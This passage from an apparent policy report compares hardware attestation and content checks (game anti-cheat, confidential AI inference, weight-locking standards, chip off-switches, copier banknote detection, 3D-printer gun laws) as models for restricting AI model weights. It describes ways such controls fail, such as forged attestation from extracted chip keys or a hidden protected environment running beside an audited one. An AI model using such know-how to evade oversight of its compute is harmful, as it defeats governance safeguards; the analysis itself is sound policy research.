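Online games are the closest existing example of attestation used against PC owners. Some players install cheats that aim for them or show opponents through walls, so the publisher has to detect changes that the owner made on purpose. Riot Games began requiring a TPM and secure boot for Valorant on Windows 11 in 2021. Electronic Arts (EA) did the same for Battlefield 6 in 2025, as did Activision for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7.

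Some cheats load before the game's anti-cheat program so they can hide from it. Secure boot makes this harder, and the TPM's record shows whether secure boot was on. For Black Ops 7, a Microsoft cloud service verifies the TPM's signed report. The TPM also gives each PC an identity that is hard to change, so a banned player can't come back just by opening a new account.

The publishers report good results. EA estimated that 98% of Battlefield 6 matches in the launch week were free of cheaters. Activision said that, of the cheaters it detected in the public test of Black Ops 7, it caught 97% within 30 minutes of their first signing in. But both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither compares the same game with and without the hardware requirement. The companies had also improved their other defences, so it is unclear how much secure boot contributed.

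Cheating continued. During the first two days of Battlefield 6's open test in August 2025, EA blocked 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper with its anti-cheat controls, and players reported about 104,000 suspected cheaters. In December 2025 Riot disclosed that four large manufacturers, Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock, had made much the same mistake. Some of their motherboards reported a memory protection as active when it had not started properly. Riot told affected players that they had to update their firmware to keep playing. An attestation report can therefore be wrong if the firmware behind it is faulty.

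Most players complied. EA said the share of its PC players with secure boot enabled rose from 62.5% to 92.5% around the time of the open test, and that about 1.5% could not enable it on their PCs. Battlefield 6's technical director, Christian Buhl, told the gaming site Eurogamer that he wished the requirement were unnecessary because it kept some people from playing.

Linux users, including people with Valve's Steam Deck handheld, cannot play these games either. They made up about 3% of users of Steam, the largest PC game store, in late 2025. Linux supports secure boot, but the anti-cheat programs run deep inside Windows, so the publishers would have to write and maintain versions for Linux. Schoen predicted something like this in 2004. He wrote that showing another system is secure enough might cost millions of dollars, and that companies have little reason to spend that on a small group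 of users, which makes the smaller system even less attractive. His example was Netrek, an open-source game that anyone could modify but whose servers accepted only copies approved by the developers.

The publishers can enforce this without locking anyone's PC. A player can turn off secure boot and still use the machine for everything else, but the game's server won't let them join a match. Banking apps use phone attestation in the same way. *Copyright and DRM* draws a similar conclusion from the early history of software copy protection. Hobbyists removed checks that ran entirely on the customer's PC, often for fun, and vendors could stop them only by keeping some essential part of the program elsewhere, such as on a server.

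A downloaded model runs offline, so it has no such part. A government could apply pressure indirectly by having banks, games and public services refuse any PC that did not attest to a working model check. The TCG disapproved of this kind of coercion in 2005. It would affect only people who used the same PC for banking and for unapproved models.

### Older PCs and Windows 11

Windows 11, which Microsoft announced in June 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0, support for secure boot and, in most cases, a processor from about 2018 or later. Microsoft had already required a TPM 2.0 in most new Windows PCs since July 2016, so the processor rule excluded many machines that had one. In 2021 the software company Lansweeper analysed about 30 million Windows devices in businesses and other organisations. It found that only 44% of the workstations had an approved processor and 53% met the TPM requirement.

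Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. The research firm Canalys estimated in 2023 that the change could turn 240 million PCs into waste, because hardly anyone would want to buy a refurbished PC without current software. In November 2025 Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said about 500 million PCs could not run Windows 11. Their owners could keep using them without updates, install Linux, or join a programme offering another year of security fixes for $30, or free on certain conditions.

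More than nine years after Microsoft began requiring the TPM in new PCs, hundreds of millions of computers still could not meet its standard. This was the case even though Microsoft controls the main PC operating system and had wide support from manufacturers, who expected to sell new machines. A check on model weights that needed a new chip would probably spread no faster.

### Google's plan for websites

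In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, an attestation system for the web. A website could use a visitor's browser to request a signed statement from a third party, such as the maker of the operating system, that the device and its software were genuine. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake accounts and cheating in browser games.

Schoen had warned of this use 20 years earlier. Microsoft's MSN site had once briefly blocked rival browsers, and people got in by setting their browsers to identify as Microsoft's. He wrote that attestation would make this workaround impossible and let any site with enough market power dictate its visitors' software. The Google engineers also saw the danger and considered having browsers withhold the statement on a small share of visits, to deter sites from rejecting everyone who lacked one.

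This did not satisfy the critics. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the plan as contrary to its principles for the web, and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers also objected. Google dropped the plan in November 2023, citing the feedback, and turned to a narrower version for web content shown inside Android apps. The web has many browser makers, and a site that required attestation would have lost visitors whose browsers did not supply it.

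Apple had introduced a similar feature in 2022 with far less protest. Its Private Access Tokens let a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device, so the site can skip the CAPTCHA. People without a token normally just get the CAPTCHA.

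## Attestation and locked weights on AI server chips

Game publishers and banks use attestation to check their customers' devices, while cloud AI companies now offer it so that customers can check the companies' servers. This use of trusted execution environments, called confidential computing, covers a server's main processor and its AI chips. It can prove which program is running and, if that program checks its weights, which model it is using. Some companies also want to use it to control weights that run on a customer's own machines, which is closer to what an allowlist would need.

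### One request, from challenge to reply

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and on the network, but a prompt normally sits unencrypted in the server's memory while the model processes it. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that in September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere offered a way to keep prompts encrypted during this step too. With this system, neither Cohere nor the cloud company that owns the servers should be able to read what a customer sends.

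Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the steps of attestation. When the server starts, its hardware hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system and the inference program, and records the state of the GPU. The protected environment generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its own memory. Before the customer sends a prompt, a small program on the customer's side sends the server a random number. The server returns a signed report, generated in response to that number, that covers the hashes and the public key.

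On servers with AMD processors, the customer's program checks the report against AMD's certificates and uses an Nvidia service to verify the GPU's part. It then compares the hashes with published values for the approved software and refuses the connection if anything differs. Otherwise, it encrypts the prompt with the server's public key, so the machines that relay it can't read it. The protected environment decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and returns an encrypted answer with a certificate for the hardware and software that produced it. On Intel servers, an Intel service checks the report and issues a token that lasts a few minutes.

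Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still be badly or dishonestly written. Cohere says its code is open, so customers can rebuild it and confirm that the hashes match. They still have to trust the chipmakers. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that anyone able to certify a chip's keys could produce a valid report for any program, without having the chip.

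### Adding the weights to the report

As on a PC, the start-up record on a server leaves out the weights, according to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*. So Tinfoil, which runs open-weight models for customers, puts a hash of the weights in a configuration file and includes that file's hash in the start-up record. Tinfoil says the server rejects any other weights and checks each piece of the weights as it reads them from the disk. In February, Tinfoil (2026) wrote that it had seen no other provider offer such a guarantee.

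This amounts to a working allowlist with one entry. The think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's system to show how outside auditors could examine a model without getting a copy of it. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33 to 38% when running a model with about 744 billion weights on eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to Tinfoil (2026). The test included extra software for inspecting the model's internals, and Tinfoil says confidential computing usually adds less overhead.

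Cohere and Tinfoil want these checks to succeed because customers pay for the proof. They turn on the protected mode themselves and publish the hashes that customers should expect. If Tinfoil loaded different weights outside the protected environment, the chip would run them normally. Tinfoil would only lack a valid report, which an owner with no customers to satisfy doesn't need.

A valid report also doesn't rule out other work on the same machine. Gloria Z notes that an operator can run a second protected environment, with another model, beside the one that reports to an auditor. An operator who hid 1% of the computing power in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could use it to perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

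### Weights that only approved machines can read

A developer may want to install a secret model on a customer's servers without letting the customer copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to do this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the protected environment. For models with dangerous capabilities, it suggests that developers might block even their own access to the unencrypted weights from the start of training.

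In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released a draft open standard for such arrangements, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The manifest identifies the weights and lists the programs that may use them. The customer's server requests the decryption key from a key service, which sends a challenge much like the one in Cohere's system. The service releases the key only if the program is on the list and the hardware's certificates are valid and unrevoked. It encrypts the key so that only the environment that sent the attestation report can open it.

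The server must also renew its permission regularly. Siddique writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a server that fails to renew must stop running the model and erase the key. The developer can therefore withdraw a model after delivering it, which is impossible with open weights.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public demonstration only simulates the exchange, running both sides in one ordinary program with invented hardware reports, a placeholder key and no model. In the demonstration, the key service accepts the approved program and rejects an altered one. The 91 accompanying tests check similar logic, and none verifies a GPU's signature.

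Siddique acknowledges that an approved program can still leak the weights if it contains a function for exporting them. Pogorelec identifies a more basic limit, which is that the service can't tell a chip's signatures from those of someone who has extracted its signing key.

As with films, encrypting weights gives their owner control only while nobody else has a readable copy. Chips that can decrypt protected weights also run ordinary ones, so the Weight Custody Manifest would not stop someone from running a Qwen model they downloaded last year. It could help a company sell a closed model for use on laptops, but only until one buyer leaked a readable copy.

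### Models that fail on the wrong chip

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests ways to tie models to chips without dedicated security hardware. Its "hard" locks derive a key from a distinctive property of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles needed for a series of additions, and use the key to scramble the weights. A small image classifier was correct 95.4% of the time with the right key and 10% with a wrong one, the same as guessing among the test's ten categories. Unscrambling takes time only when the model loads.

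The quirk must be hard to guess and differ between approved and unapproved chips. The clock count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. It was also identical for Nvidia's RTX 3090 gaming card and RTX A6000 workstation card, so it couldn't restrict a model to just one of them. The initial contents of a chip's memory provide more than 256 bits and can identify a single chip, but Clifford and colleagues noted on a 2025 poster that using them requires firmware support that is missing.

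Their "soft" locks use fine-tuning to make a model work well only in a form that suits the approved chips. The form might be a particular number format or a degree of pruning, which means setting some of the weights to zero. The training minimises

L(approved) + λ(ε − L(unapproved))²

where L is the model's error in each form, ε is the high error wanted in the unapproved form, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. In one test, an image classifier scored 94% in the approved form and about 10% in the other.

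The results were uneven. When the two forms were different 8-bit formats, the lock lowered the model's accuracy by about 40 percentage points on approved hardware and by only 6 or 7 points more than that on unapproved hardware. An unapproved chip could also imitate the approved one, though this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. In some tests, further training restored most of the lost accuracy.

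Clifford and colleagues state that none of these locks provides security on its own. They also exclude attackers who have physical access to an approved chip, as the buyer of a consumer device would. The locks might still discourage casual copying of a model its developer wants to keep private.

### Circuits that stop or slow the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design meant to withstand an attacker who has the chip. The design scatters thousands of small licence checks through the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. An attacker usually needs to find only one flaw, but here would have to disable most of the checks without damaging the circuits around them.

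Each check generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it. The check verifies the signature and adds to a counter, which falls with every operation the circuit performs. When the counter reaches zero, the circuit stops. The chip stores only a public key, so it holds no secret to steal. A check needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 checks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, even by a secret project with $1 billion to spend. The design has not been built, and a flaw in the checks could block legitimate work.

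The circuits would also be small enough for a gaming card, since 10,000 checks would take up about 2% of a chip with 20 billion transistors. The bigger problem is that the counters return to zero whenever the chip loses power. A server may run for months, but many people switch off their PC every night, so their graphics card would need a new licence each morning before it could do anything.

Princeton researchers Ma and Forzani have designed circuits that slow AI work instead of stopping the chip. Their paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), describes four ways to restrict the fast memory that a GPU uses during inference. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100 server chip, the strongest cut performance by 80%, either while the model was reading a prompt or while it was writing the answer. Each mechanism added about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits or fewer,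 which is negligible on a modern GPU.

The same restrictions slowed six other kinds of work far less, except for a scientific simulation that relies on the same memory. They were more selective than switching off some of the GPU's cores, which slowed nearly everything. The six included graphics samples but no modern games, so the effect on features such as DLSS is unknown. For a home user, an 80% cut would reduce 27 tokens a second to about 5, which is still close to reading speed. The same cut would be a much bigger obstacle to an automated attack that has to generate millions of tokens.

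Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, and they leave open what would trigger a slowdown. They suggest that the chip might classify the model's behaviour itself, which depends on advances in understanding how models work, or respond to a signed command from a trusted authority. An offline PC would not receive the command. Detecting the forbidden work was also the weak part of Nvidia's mining limiter, and a better way of slowing the chip does not improve detection.

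A chip would not need to recognize approved weights if its maker built one model's weights into the circuits. Gloria Z considers this possible in theory but too inflexible for the industry, since each new model would need a new chip. A phone maker could perhaps use such a chip for a built-in assistant, but the phone's other processors could still run other models.

### Protection that depends on a guarded building

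Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in trusted execution environments, and in 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its attestation. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the technology to withstand such attacks.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access among the remaining risks. Its customers can probably accept this, because the servers are in locked buildings and the cloud company would lose business if caught tampering. Gloria Z thinks cameras and locked cages are a reasonable deterrent to a dishonest employee but doubts that today's hardware would be enough if a government held the chips. Home users have far less money than a government but the same unsupervised access to the hardware.

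FlexHEG's designers consider sealing the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering and permanently disables the chip. A forum discussion, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, argues that destroying a chip is easier than deciding when to do it. If the air conditioning fails, the heat may trigger the tamper response. If nobody may open the enclosure, a small fault can mean throwing away an expensive chip. A guarded data centre makes these problems easier to handle, because the enclosure only has to delay a thief until the guards respond, and authorised staff can open it for repairs.

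Gaming cards get hot and dusty, and their owners open PCs to clean them and replace fans. Sensors strict enough to stop a determined owner would probably destroy many cards whose owners had done nothing wrong. The cost would also be harder to absorb on a gaming card. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2%. That allows $300 to $600 for protecting a $30,000 server chip, whereas an entire RTX 3060 gaming card cost $329.

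Licence checks and throttling circuits would transfer best to consumer devices because they take up little space and do not rely on guards, but neither can distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one. Attestation is also cheap enough, since phones already use it, but its keys are less safe in a home than in a data centre. If a chip's key leaks, a developer can refuse to send that chip any more models but cannot take back those it could already decrypt.

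## Copiers and 3D printers that refuse certain files

Colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, a check that serves the public, whereas console locks and film encryption mainly protect companies' income. The copier check has lasted more than 20 years and most people never notice it, so it is the strongest case for building content checks into ordinary devices. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could extend the idea to 3D printers, which would have to refuse to make gun parts.

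### How copiers recognise money

The central banks of the G10, a group of rich industrial countries, began studying the counterfeiting threat from colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, according to Currency News. In May 2000 their governors authorised a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit money. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, now has 36 member banks and printing authorities.

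The system works because central banks put machine-readable marks on their notes. One is a pattern of small circles, often called Omron rings. Firmware in most modern copiers, scanners and printers checks for this pattern and stops or distorts the copy if it finds it, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. Another mark is a digital watermark in the note's artwork, made by the American company Digimarc, whose current contract runs to the end of 2029.

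Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. According to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), the central banks gave the code to the industry for free, and it appeared in Adobe Photoshop in October 2003. Adobe said other software companies had used it earlier. The Federal Reserve would not say how many, because it had signed confidentiality agreements with them.

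The central banks report that counterfeiting remains low overall. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes the system as one of several layers of protection, so its own contribution is hard to judge. Notes have security features that shopkeepers can check by eye or touch, and these would keep many bad copies out of circulation even if every copier could copy banknotes. There is better evidence that the system has lasted and been widely adopted than that it reduces crime.

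Several conditions helped it last. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that fairly few companies make ordinary printers, and that they keep their designs proprietary and discourage customers from modifying them. The check also has few banknote designs to recognize, and they change slowly. If each of the 36 members issues about six denominations, there are roughly 200 current designs, and fewer in practice because the euro countries share theirs. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a realistic copy of a banknote, so the check barely inconveniences customers and hobbyists have little reason to attack it.

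Blocking copies of banknotes may depend most on the issuers wanting machines to recognise their notes. Nobody who designs an illegal gun part or strips the safeguards from an AI model would add a mark to help a device refuse it. An allowlist of models avoids this problem because the marks go on approved files, whose developers want them to run. But a device with an allowlist would refuse every unmarked model, whereas a copier prints any page it doesn't recognise as a banknote.

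### What three states proposed for 3D printers

A 3D printer builds an object in layers. A program called a slicer divides a digital design into those layers and turns them into instructions that the printer's firmware carries out. The state measures would require a check at some point in this process, before printing starts.

| State | What printers would have to block | Who would judge the detection | Status in early December 2026 |
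|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Guns, their major components and machine-gun conversion parts | An expert group advises; a state agency sets the standard | Law since 27 May; sales ban not yet in force |
| California | Guns and machine-gun conversion devices | A standards body goes first; the state Department of Justice then sets the minimum | Law since 26 September; no duty on makers yet |
| Washington | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, and conversion parts | Makers attest to the attorney general | Died on 12 March |

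New York's rule also covers computer-controlled milling machines, which cut parts out of solid material. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a working group a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to issue rules. The sales ban starts a year after that, probably in 2029 at the earliest. If the group finds that blocking is not technically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group reverses that finding. The division may keep a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, for developers to test their software against.

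A gun company that breaks the ban would owe $5,000 for each printer. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts buyers who hold both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence and have the attorney general's written permission for the purchase.

California's law depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. From July 2027 at the latest, the state must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If the state finds one, it has 24 months to write its own rules, and the sales ban begins a year later. A standard found at a July 2027 check could lead to a ban in mid-2030. No such standard appears to exist yet, and if there is still none on 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking.

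The Californian bill started out much stricter, according to the successive versions on CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). At first, the state would have certified detection software itself. By June, the bill had manufacturers vouching for their own printers, under standards that included acceptable rates of missed parts and false refusals, and made it a crime to disable the check to make guns. The final law leaves out the crime and the explicit error rates. It lets the state accept manufacturers' own certification, so printers might go on sale without independent testing.

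Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) set the most demanding standard. From July 2027, it would have required printers to have blocking that "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. Manufacturers would have had to attest to compliance under penalty of perjury, Hoodline (2026) reported. Few locks on consoles and phones have kept out skilled users for long, and their makers had far more money to spend than a company selling printers for a few hundred dollars. After the bill failed, the governor signed a separate law against 3D-printed guns, which does not notably affect normal use of printers, according to the trade site Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

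Prosecutors have also asked manufacturers directly, as central banks did. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports that in July the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, urging them to adopt blocking technology.

### Supporters and opponents

The gun-control group Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, argues that existing laws mostly punish people after they have made a gun, while a check in the printer could stop them from making one. Its statement in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists recent cases, including that of a San Jose teenager arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Some of these people might well have given up if their printer had refused the file.

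The scale of the problem is less clear. Everytown reports that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but the starting number may have been very small. Federal figures show about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. As Lieb (2026) pointed out in a report for the Associated Press, they do not show how many of these guns were 3D-printed.

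The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, yet its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it more of a political statement. The hardware company Adafruit argues that blocking would harm education and innovation while doing little to stop criminals, according to 3D Printing Industry. Printago, which makes software for businesses that run many printers, expects false refusals to cause missed deadlines. Its customers print toy cannons, costume props and miniature swords for tabletop games.

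The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that such laws would tie printers to their manufacturers' own software. For example, the June version of the Californian bill allowed a printer that accepts instructions only from a single slicer (the program that converts a 3D model into printer instructions), which would check for gun files. Under that design, a blocklist of gun files would need an allowlist of programs, as a check on model weights would. Most hobby printers run open-source software that owners expect to change, so this would be a much bigger restriction than banknote detection was for copiers. The June bill also left room for designs compatible with open-source printers, if they were equally hard to defeat.

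Another objection is privacy. Weinberg doubts that a printer has enough processing power to analyse complicated shapes, and sending every design to a server instead would expose inventors' work and require a connection that many printers lack. Printers may also lose resale value, because California's final law bans selling any printer without the check once its rules take effect. The law has no exception for second-hand printers, although the state may add one.

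Opponents also raise free speech, as the Abundance Institute has done for model weights. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a federal appeals court considering New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files held in 2026 that computer code is inherently functional, so anyone claiming constitutional protection for code has to show that it expresses ideas. If courts applied the same test to weights, a developer would have to show that the weights express ideas, not just that they are information.

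### What the detectors can recognise

Supporters say the technology to make 3D printers refuse certain files already exists. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, disputes this, and its *California* (2026) cites 3D-printing professionals who think nobody can build it. Physna, which sells software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that its methods were ready for the job.

In *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) turned 3D models into 61,340 small images of guns and nine other kinds of object, then trained a neural network that classified guns with 98.16% accuracy. Sorting ten known kinds of object is much easier than screening whatever people choose to print. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many errors were missed guns and how many were harmless objects mistaken for guns.

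Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* describes a more recent prototype that checks files for one kind of part, a device that makes a Glock pistol fire automatically. The prototype's developers think the method would extend to other parts and that the open question is now how to standardise and govern it. For actual use, they want it to refuse fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless files and miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 forbidden ones. Guaranteeing those rates would take 10 to 100 times as much data.

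Even a detector that good would mostly refuse harmless prints, because gun parts are rare. Let p be the share of print jobs that are gun parts, f the share of harmless jobs that the detector refuses, and m the share of gun parts that it misses. The share of refusals that are mistakes is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

Decker estimates that there are over 3 million 3D printers worldwide. Suppose each does 100 jobs a year and one job in 100,000 is a gun part. At Columbia's target rates, the printers would stop nearly all of the 3,000 gun parts but also refuse about 30,000 harmless jobs, so 91% of refusals would be mistakes. That is only one harmless job in 10,000, which most owners might accept if they could appeal quickly. At a false-refusal rate of 1%, the printers would refuse 3 million harmless jobs a year.

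The mistakes would also affect some users more than others. Rory Mir of the EFF told Lieb that ordinary pipes might look like gun parts and an S-shaped wall hanger like a conversion part. A printer that made this mistake would repeatedly refuse someone who sells wall hangers. Weinberg adds that software can't tell what a part is for, since a switch for a gun's safety catch looks much like a switch for a door. GNET cites a study that found more than 2,100 designs for 3D-printed guns, about ten times the number of banknote designs, and the guns' designers are free to change them.

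### Blocklists and allowlists

Banknote detection, the gun laws and Nvidia's mining limiter all use blocklists, which permit everything they don't recognise as forbidden. An allowlist only has to recognise approved items, which is technically easier for AI models because a signature and a hash can identify an approved file with practically no risk of confusion.

A blocklist of model hashes would be just as exact and would rarely refuse a harmless model by mistake, but it would miss every altered copy. Weinberg describes the same weakness in lists of gun files, where a small change produces a new hash without affecting how the part works. Matching similar weights would catch more copies, but it would also catch harmless fine-tuned models, just as a shape detector catches wall hangers. A blocklist also can't include a dangerous model until somebody finds it, and by then people may have been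 running it for weeks.

An allowlist would refuse that model from the day it appeared. It would still allow dangerous models that an evaluator approved by mistake, and approved models that became dangerous when combined with new software. False refusals would be far more common. If the list included only the most popular 1.5% of Hugging Face models and one in a hundred of the rest were dangerous, 99% of the models it refused would be harmless. These refusals would mainly affect researchers, small developers and companies with private models.

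Under a blocklist, the authority has to find each dangerous item and justify listing it, and other people may suffer if it is slow. An allowlist instead makes developers apply and wait, even if their models could hurt nobody. Officials would probably lean towards refusal, since the public would blame them for approving a model that helped an attacker but would seldom hear about a useful one that was delayed.

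Nobody has seriously proposed an allowlist for 3D printers, because people buy them largely to make things nobody has made before. Similarly, many people download open-weight models to change them. A blocklist would let them do that and could still discourage casual misuse of a few notorious models.
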